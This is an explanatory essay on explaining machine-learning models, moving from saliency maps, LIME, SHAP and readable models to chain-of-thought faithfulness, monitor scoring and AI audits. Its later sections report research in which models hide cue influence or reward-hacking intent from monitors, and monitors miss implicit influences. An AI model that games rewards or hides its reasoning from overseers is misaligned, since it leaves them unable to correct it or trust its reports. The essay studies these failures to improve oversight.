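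The asthma curve looks wrong only to someone who knows that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients, so a reader without medical training might have accepted it. The model also had only 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to review in an afternoon.

### Saliency maps

Neural networks have no such curves to inspect, so researchers have developed methods that explain their outputs from the outside or by tracing calculations through the network. For image classifiers, a common choice is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influence the output most. In the simplest version, the method calculates how much the score for a label would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2. For an image x and a score S(x), the whole map is

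E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The method colours the pixels with the largest gradients. On a chest X-ray, the colours might show a doctor that the classifier is responding to the lungs, or to a name tag in the corner.

Raw gradient maps look noisy, and several variants produce cleaner ones. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank "baseline" image to the real one. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

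Even a good saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. In Rudin's example of a husky photograph, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Publishing only the husky map would make the classifier look sensible.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change drastically. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the wrong labels.

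Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation and a combination of it with GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, so someone judging by eye could easily have taken the map for a real explanation.

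Later work narrowed this finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, and found that even guided backpropagation passed the test. They concluded that the result depends partly on the images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test, applying it to a newer kind of image network built so that people can trace its output to patches of the image. The maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights.

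However, passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model. The map can still highlight the wrong things, and for most images nobody knows what the correct map would be.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and co-authors introduced in 2016, needs only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. To explain why the bank's neural network gave an applicant a score of 590, LIME creates perhaps 5,000 copies of the application with small changes to details such as income and debt. It gets the network's score for each copy, then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real application. The formula might show that, for applicants like this one, each extra £1,000 of income adds 4 points and each extra £1,000 of debt removes 7.

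The formula describes the network only for applicants similar to this one. For a richer applicant, extra income might make no difference. The formula also depends on how LIME alters the copies, and some copies may describe people who are very unlikely to exist, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years of credit history. The network was not trained on such people, so its scores for them may be meaningless.

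Mistakes in using the software can also be hard to spot. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that the most obvious way of reading LIME's stored results reversed every local formula, so that whatever raised the score appeared to lower it. The researchers caught the error during development, and now test their code on a model they know always raises its output when one input is raised. A bank that made the same mistake could send its customers well-written letters saying that the factors that raised their scores had lowered them, and vice versa.

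### SHAP and the loan model

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a model's output among its inputs using a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a version of the loan model uses only income and postcode to score applicants from 0 to 100. For one applicant, the scores are as follows.

| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
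| Nothing about the applicant | 50 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Postcode only | 70 |
| Income and postcode | 90 |

The two inputs together raise the score by 40 points. If the model learns the income first, income adds 10 points (from 50 to 60) and postcode then adds 30 (from 60 to 90). If it learns the postcode first, postcode adds 20 points and income then adds 20. A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all possible orders:

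- income: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15
- postcode: (30 + 20) / 2 = 25

The values add up to the 40-point rise, as Shapley values always do. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the model knows only the inputs in S. The pneumonia records have 46 features, which can form about 70 trillion sets, so software estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts.

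The 25 points are an average over situations, some of which never arise for a real applicant, so it would be a mistake to read them as the effect of the postcode. If the model already has the income, hiding the postcode lowers the score by 30 points. The average doesn't show that people in this postcode are more likely to repay, or why the model gives them higher scores. It also can't be used to predict how the score would change if the applicant moved, because that depends on the new postcode.

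The Shapley values also depend on how SHAP fills in missing inputs, which it has to do because an ordinary model needs every input. Suppose a different model doesn't use postcodes and gives our applicant 90 because of a high income. The average score across all applicants is 50. If SHAP draws the missing income from all applicants, the average score given the postcode is still 50, so income gets 40 points and postcode gets none. If SHAP draws it from people in the same postcode, and the postcode is a wealthy one, the average score given the postcode might be 70. Income then gets (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points and postcode gets (20 + 0) / 2 = 10, even though the model doesn't use postcodes.

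An investigator looking for discrimination could therefore clear or accuse the same bank depending on a software setting. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 0 describes what the model computes, while the 10 also reflects the tendency of rich people to live near each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of these methods to such unstated choices, including the baseline and the use of implausible inputs, and treats causal misreading as a separate failure.

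SHAP's numbers can still be useful if someone tests them. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe engineers who used SHAP to identify the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then trained a controller to act on them. The controller was very effective, which is better evidence for SHAP's explanation than its plausibility. Vinuesa and colleagues nevertheless warn that post hoc explanations can give people a false sense of understanding.

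### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision, such as £1,000 less debt or another 22 months of credit history. A program searches for this change without dividing up the score. The applicant gets something to act on, and the bank can confirm the explanation by running the altered application through the model.

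There are usually several such changes, and somebody has to decide which is smallest, for example whether £1,000 of debt is a smaller change than 22 months of history. A bank may sensibly limit the program to changes that an applicant can make. The program will then never report that a different postcode or sex would have led to approval, even though those changes would expose discrimination. An investigator should test them directly, as the auditor in the earlier example did with paired applications.

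Rudin also points to the difficulty of accounting for facts the model doesn't have. Suppose the applicant is about to start a much better job. From the letter about £1,000 of debt, the bank's staff can't tell how much weight to give the new job. With the three-weight formula, they could at least work out how the higher income would change the score.

### Do explanations expose shortcuts?

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the training images but have nothing to do with the task. Ribeiro and co-authors used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Researchers found that one medical classifier predicted hip fractures partly from the type of scanner, and that another used the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which described the equipment and not the patient's condition. Hospitals tend to use portable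 machines for patients too ill to move, so such a cue can improve a model's test results and then fail in a hospital with different practices. Rudin criticises post hoc explanation but thinks that even an explained black box would have revealed the "portable" problem.

These cases show that explanations can expose a shortcut, but not how often they do, because shortcuts that go unnoticed are not reported. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts themselves (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, every image of one class carried a visual cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to an ordinary image switched the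 answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, saliency maps usually highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate and above 0.75 as high. But the maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag for networks that ignored it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dog photographs. No method reliably revealed a network's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

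Errors are harder to find when an engineer suspects nothing and looks only at ordinary images. A saliency map of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight a tag. The maps from faulty and sound networks differed somewhat on such images, but an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with. Concept methods, which measure how much a prediction depends on an idea such as "stripes", have a similar limitation, because the user has to supply the idea.

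Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
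|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept method (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept method rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had no warning, though the median ratings are slightly more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. But the lower rating was still a 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital would not withdraw a model because its engineers felt neutral about it.

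*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more hopeful view, arguing that some post hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. A method may well produce a signal that a statistical test can detect but a person looking at a map cannot. Such a signal would help a laboratory that has many models to compare, but not an engineer working alone.

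All of these experiments involve accidental faults. A party under examination can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Does seeing the workings help people notice mistakes?

Readable models might help users more, since there is no doubt about whether the explanation is faithful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total, recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, but only some people saw the formula behind the prediction. The formula used either two features or eight.

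The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It worked well for ordinary apartments but overpriced a one-bedroom with three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. The researchers included this apartment to see who would notice the error.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula understood the model well enough to be the best at guessing its predictions. But the estimates of people who saw either formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than those of people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment scaled prices down to typical US levels and got the same result. For another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had any model to use made worse estimates than people who had none.

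In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but the groups did not differ significantly when there was one.

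The participants were not property experts, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The study's design also provides some evidence in favour of readable models, because the researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment after reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. The formula therefore exposed the fault to people who were looking for one, but it didn't help participants who were estimating prices for a series of apartments. Similarly, the people who found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model were examining the model, not treating patients. A loan officer with 60 applications to process is in the same position as the online participants, and a warning that an application is unusual might help more than an explanation of the score.

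*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the evidence on whether explanations generally help users mixed, and notes that they sometimes reduce overreliance on a model. It distinguishes whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning from whether that accuracy improves the user's understanding. To study the link, the researchers varied how correct the explanations were and measured how well people could predict the model's output. But better prediction would not show that users catch more errors. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula became better at predicting the model's output and worse at correcting a serious mistake.

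*CoAX* (2026) studies how people reason with explanations such as SHAP and LIME. The researchers observed participants' strategies and modelled the mental processes behind them, including limited attention and the recall of examples. They argue that finding where users' reasoning goes wrong is more useful than reporting that an explanation confused them. This seems right, and it may lead to better displays. It also implies that the same SHAP values could help one user and mislead another.

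### Should important decisions require readable models?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her main argument is that a post hoc explanation can't be entirely faithful to the model. If it reproduced everything the black box computes, it could replace the black box. So the explanation has to be wrong somewhere, and users don't know where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the model's dangerous errors could be among them.

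Matching a model's outputs doesn't make an explanation accurate either, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin applies this to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The journalists fitted a formula that included race to the program's scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS may have used only those and still produced scores that a formula that includes race could match. The postcode example has the same problem, since postcode received 10 points although the model never used it. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" and reserve the word "explanation" for what the model does. This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, since a program can harm a group without using race as an input.

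Rudin also points to mistakes in data entry. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The three-rule list from Florida uses only age, sex and prior offences, and she says it predicts about as accurately as COMPAS.

Rudin argues that the supposed loss of accuracy from using readable models is a myth, at least for data organised into meaningful features such as age and income. When she worked on failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions by much more. She concedes that readable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that companies find it harder to profit from a model that fits on an index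 card.

Newer evidence suggests that readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones, but usually not by much. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises two studies. In the first, which covered 16 pharmaceutical tasks, opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin. The second, on public policy problems, found no direct trade-off. It also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain, which is evidence against Rudin's view. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Models that add up curves, like the one for pneumonia, were among the best at predicting quantities. Methods that search for the shortest possible model took much longer to train. Comparisons among readable methods can help a developer choose one, but they can't show what the developer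 gives up by not using an opaque model.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* gives the most direct reply. The opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model, so it would correctly rank about 17 more out of every 1,000 pairs of cases. The researchers then turned the explanations of the opaque model into predictors and found that little accuracy was lost. They argue that one can therefore keep the better model and still learn most of what a readable one would have shown.

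This weakens Rudin's claim that explanations are too unfaithful to trust, but it doesn't address her worry about dangerous errors. The loss is an average over all cases, so a set of explanations could match a pneumonia model almost perfectly on average and still misdescribe how it handles patients with asthma. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects more broadly that post hoc explanations approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to how it reasons. That describes LIME fairly, but it is less fair to gradients, which come directly from the model's calculations.

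Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report the accuracy of the best readable model. This seems hard to object to, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a figure for each case. If the bank's neural network beat an additive model by 0.002, the bank would have to explain why that gain justified losing the ability to check the model curve by curve. Neither rule would help much with large language models, because no readable model can do the same tasks, though language models can write out reasoning before they answer.

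## Does a language model's written reasoning show what drives its answers?

Suppose the bank uses a large language model to assess loan applications. Before recommending a refusal, the model writes three paragraphs about the applicant's income, debts and short credit history. Researchers call such text a chain of thought. It looks like an explanation in plain English from the model itself, whereas LIME and SHAP reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Many of the strongest models in mathematics, science and coding are now reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought because this improves their answers.

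A language model's written reasoning can affect its answer. The model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a sum it writes in the first paragraph can affect what it writes in the third. But most of the calculation takes place inside the network and never appears as text. Training usually rewards a correct final answer, whether or not the text accurately describes how the model got there. A model assessing a loan application could therefore respond mainly to the applicant's postcode and still write three sensible paragraphs about credit history.

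In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, settle on an answer. They cut off the chain of thought at different points and made the model answer immediately. They also asked a second language model what answer, if any, each unfinished text had reached. On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly test recall, the interrupted model often gave its eventual answer from the beginning, long before the second model could find one in the text. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the interrupted model did much worse when cut off early, then improved more closely in step with the second model, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

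Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easy questions "performative". The reasons given may still be good, since a model that retrieves the right fact at once can then justify it correctly, but they aren't a record of how the model arrived at the answer. Written reasoning seems more likely to be informative when the question is too hard to answer without it.

### Four claims about readable reasoning

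People who say that readable reasoning makes a model easier to oversee may mean several things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer read the reasoning? | Access to the text |
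| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the internal calculation that produced the answer? | Tests that read the model's internal activity and, where possible, change it |
| Mechanistic localisability | Can researchers find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Changes to that part that alter the behaviour predictably |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a monitor detect a specified behaviour? | The monitor's accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple baseline |

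A monitor here is a person or program, usually another language model, that reads the reasoning for signs of the behaviour. Monitorability is the only property with a detection rate, because it is the only one that describes a check. Li and colleagues report two case studies in which they had evidence for one property but not another.

In one study, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with the step in which the model identifies a vulnerability. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The stated reasoning therefore seems to have had some connection with whatever produced the verdict.

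A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but matched the human label only 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two other models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

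The jury accepted one analysis that wrongly claimed that null characters hidden in a string would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. The functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the copies fit. The task was difficult but not hopeless, since an independent expert who saw the same material as the jury agreed moderately well with the original human labels. The jury agreed only slightly with either the expert or the labels.

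In the other study, the same model answered exam questions after reading that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. It chose that option for 112 of 398 questions. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 then correctly sorted all 22 cases by whether the answer had changed. But seven attempts to trace the change to a compact part of the network failed. Of the reasoning traces examined, 73% mentioned the expert, though this doesn't establish that the expert's opinion affected the answer in the way the text described.

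Neither study separates the properties cleanly. The internal evidence in the security study is borderline (p = 0.051 for the changed verdicts), and Li and colleagues accept that it doesn't fully establish faithfulness. In the exam study, the monitor was also given the correct answers. A rule based only on the final answer would also have got all 22 cases right, so the monitor's perfect score is no evidence that the reasoning helped.

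Still, the main argument holds. If a monitor fails, the reasoning may be unfaithful, or the monitor may have misinterpreted it. If the monitor succeeds, the reasoning may still describe the calculation inaccurately. Li and colleagues want researchers to state which links between model, text, answer and monitor they have tested and which they have assumed. In their example, a university wants to use DeepSeek-14B as a tutor. Their evidence would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed by an expert's opinion, in cases like those tested, but not showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

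### The hint test

Researchers usually can't see what caused a model's answer, so a common test of faithfulness introduces a known cause. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with B. A researcher asks the same question but adds a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the answer as influenced by the hint. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the professor.

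faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all influenced answers

If the professor's opinion changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 25 of them, the rate is 25%. Yanda Chen and co-authors reported this rate in 2025 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. At these rates, someone relying on the reasoning would miss the cue's influence more often than not.

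*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using the same six types of cue in somewhat different words. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% in 2025, scored 74.8%.

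Young's result doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 had become twice as faithful, because the study used more explicit cues, which may be easier for a model to mention, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. DeepSeek may also have updated the model.

The measured rate of faithful reasoning also depends heavily on the judge. Young scored the same answers in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the second, a program accepted any text that contained keywords such as "professor", and three other language models judged the rest. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the first method rated 53.9% of the reasoning faithful and the second rated 97.3%. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but argues for C on other grounds can count as faithful under one method and unfaithful under the other. Rates are therefore safer to compare within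 a study than between studies.

In Young's study, how often the reasoning acknowledged an influential cue depended heavily on the type of cue. The rate was only 35.5% for claims that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, but 79.4% for claims that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 94.6% for harmful hints and under 2% for helpful ones. These results are somewhat reassuring for safety, because cues that would worry an overseer seem more likely to appear in the text. They are less reassuring for the bank's applicants, because a loan officer's casual remark is closer to the cues that were left out of the reasoning.

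Applicants would probably see even less than these figures suggest. A simple keyword search found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the cue, but it may be missing simply because a final answer is often a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

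The hint test can measure only the effects of cues that researchers think to plant. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test works less well as models improve. Stronger models are less likely to follow a misleading cue, so researchers have fewer influenced answers to examine, even if the models' explanations are as unfaithful as before.

### Predicting the model's next answer

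Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers describe a second patient, who differs from the first in only one or two details, to another language model. This predictor has to guess what the original model will answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

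NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A useless explanation gives 0%, one that allows perfect prediction gives 100%, and one that makes predictions worse gives a negative value.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, staff turnover, marketing and moral dilemmas. The explanations helped for every model, with an NSG of 11% to 37%. Most of the results are about explanations that models give to users, but Mayne and colleagues drew the same conclusion from chains of thought.

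A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings. That may be right, but the difference is small. An outsider who saw only the case and the answer could have written explanations that gave most of the benefit.

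Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, which killed the men again. The sex of the victims seems to have mattered more than the stated principle, which would have led a reader to expect the car to continue straight both times. The average NSG was only 6% for these dilemmas, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

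NSG also depends on how consistently the model answers, as Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three fairly small models to reason more briefly, which makes a model cheaper to run. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 set-ups, mainly because the models' answers varied more from run to run.

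Before this training, the model Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for about 1% of the others. In one set-up, the trained model predicted diabetes in 91% of runs for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, and its NSG on this task fell from 77% to 12%. A doctor who relied on the explanation would be misled, even if the reasoning was no less honest than before and the model had simply become erratic.

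The average obscures a more serious problem in the pairs of cases where the small change between patients altered the model's answer. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked at these pairs separately, the chains of thought of the original models, which had not been trained for brevity, made the predictors 2 to 3 percentage points worse. An investigator would most like to predict these cases, because they reveal which details change a decision.

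### Scoring a monitor

An overseer may not need to know everything that led to an answer, as long as a monitor flags a particular problem when it occurs. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) proposed a score for this, g-mean², which combines detection with the avoidance of false alarms. One of the paper's tests resembles the hint test, and the professor's opinion can illustrate it.

Suppose the model answers C in 50% of runs with the professor's opinion and in 20% of runs without it. The opinion raises the share of C answers by 30 points, so it accounts for at least 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%, of the C answers given when it is present. Nobody can tell which ones, because the model might have answered C anyway. A monitor therefore gets the maximum adjusted detection rate of 1 if it flags at least 60% of the C answers. If it flags 45% of them, its rate is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

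The score also uses two true negative rates, which measure how often the monitor correctly stays silent. Say that it raises no alarm in 95% of runs without the opinion, and in 80% of runs where the opinion was present but the model gave a different answer. Then

g-mean² = adjusted detection rate × √(true negative rate without cue × true negative rate with cue)

= 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.65

The g-mean² score is more informative than a detection rate alone because a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. However, a monitor that flags the right number of C answers gets full marks for detection even if it picks the wrong ones.

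### Which influences do monitors catch?

Guan and co-authors found that leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, with overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), Duzan and Stickland suspected that many monitoring tests were too easy. Their prompts often tell the model to hide something or give it a reason to, and the model then tends to discuss this in its reasoning. In ordinary use, an irrelevant detail can affect an answer without any such prompting.

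They tested seven reasoning models in both situations. In the implicit version, a user might mention in passing that people have criticised an airline's labour practices. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on this detail and not to reveal it. The table shows how often a monitor based on GPT-5 detected the influence when the tested model's behaviour had changed.

| Task | Implicit influence | Explicit influence |
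|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options, such as flights | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Answering hard questions after examples with a pattern in the answers' positions | 19% | 60% |
| Choosing a software library for a coding task | 93% | 94% |

A model might switch airlines after the remark about labour practices and then justify the choice entirely by price and timing. A letter that gives a short credit history as the reason for a refusal based on postcode has the same fault. The monitor missed most such cases even though the researchers had told it which detail to look for, and a real overseer would rarely have that information. A better monitor might not help much. Duzan and Stickland combined five monitors and counted a case as detected if any of them flagged it, but this detected only 27% of implicit influences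 on everyday choices.

Detection improved when the model could not be influenced without reasoning. In some prompts, the link between an airline and the wrongdoing ran through a long chain of companies, which the model had to trace step by step. On the everyday choices that the researchers could rewrite in this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%, so the monitor still missed about half the cases. The improvement fits the finding that reasoning is less performative on harder questions.

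Explicit influences are harder to monitor than their detection rates suggest, because they also produced more false alarms. Duzan and Stickland calculated g-mean² with the plain detection rate instead of the adjusted one. For everyday choices, this gives 0.16 for implicit influences (0.162 × √(0.971 × 0.994)) and 0.49 for explicit ones. For the ratings, the two scores were almost the same (0.49 and 0.50). The monitor often flagged models that had discussed the user's instruction but hadn't changed their rating.

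Evidence on whether written reasoning reveals reward hacking is mixed. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing what the user asked. According to Duzan and Stickland, Bowen Baker and co-authors (2025) found that a monitor detected more reward hacking when given the chain of thought than when given only the model's actions. But Young reports that when Chen and co-authors trained models in settings where exploiting cues could earn a high score, the models acknowledged doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

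The two results may differ because cheating on a programming task usually takes some planning, while choosing a hinted answer takes none. If so, monitoring should catch an agent planning to break into a government portal more reliably than a model that marks down job candidates for an irrelevant detail. The studies of hints and asides can't settle this, because they involve short tasks rather than agents that work for hours.

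### A useful but fragile opportunity

In 2025, Tomek Korbak and 40 co-authors described monitoring a model's written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. People can search the reasoning for harmful intentions or bad logic and respond to what they find. Few other methods let them look so directly for a plan as well as its results, and a monitor can be useful even if it misses a good deal. The opportunity is fragile because it depends on the text continuing to reflect how the model reasons, and further training can change that.

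Baker and co-authors found that models penalised during training for reasoning about reward hacking learned to hide their intent and kept hacking. A developer who uses a monitor's alarms to train a model may therefore get fewer alarms but just as much misbehaviour. To keep the model's reasoning readable, the developer has to leave objectionable reasoning unpenalised.

Training for brevity has harmed monitoring less so far. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to write chains of thought up to 70% shorter, and the g-mean² for detecting sycophancy fell by no more than 0.08 on all but one test. That test used medical questions with a sentence that named a wrong answer as the one most doctors or colleagues would give. Under the tightest length limit, one model's score on it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some of the shortened chains of thought no longer mentioned the other doctors, while others presented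 them as agreeing with the model's own conclusion. The models had only 4 to 8 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Outsiders may find it hard to investigate such changes because companies don't always release the full chain of thought. Duzan and Stickland, for example, could get only summaries of the Claude 4.5 models' reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop the hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An outside examiner who finds no problems in a summary therefore can't tell whether the full reasoning also had no problems.

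## What must an auditor see, and what does a clean result prove?

What an audit can establish depends on how much the developer lets the auditor see and how well the behaviour the auditor samples represents the rest. Limited access is a common problem in auditing. For example, an examiner may get only summaries of a model's reasoning.

### From claim to remedy

Suppose the bank adds a chatbot built on a large language model to its website, and claims that the chatbot doesn't reveal one customer's details to another. Before anyone can test this claim, the bank and its auditor have to turn it into a criterion by deciding what counts as a leak, which version of the chatbot the claim covers, and how many leaks are too many. Say they settle on at most one leak per 1,000 conversations.

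The auditor then draws 3,000 prompts at random from customers' past conversations, sends them to the chatbot and reads the answers. If 12 answers contain another customer's details, the leak rate is 0.4% and the auditor finds a breach.

To fix the leaks, the bank could train the model not to give those 12 answers, or cut the chatbot's connection to other customers' records. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that training on known failures may leave the underlying problem in place. Such training is also the main remedy open to someone who has seen only the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Whatever the bank does, the auditor should test again with new prompts, because the bank may have fixed only the 12 known leaks.

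### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. The table applies them to the chatbot.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
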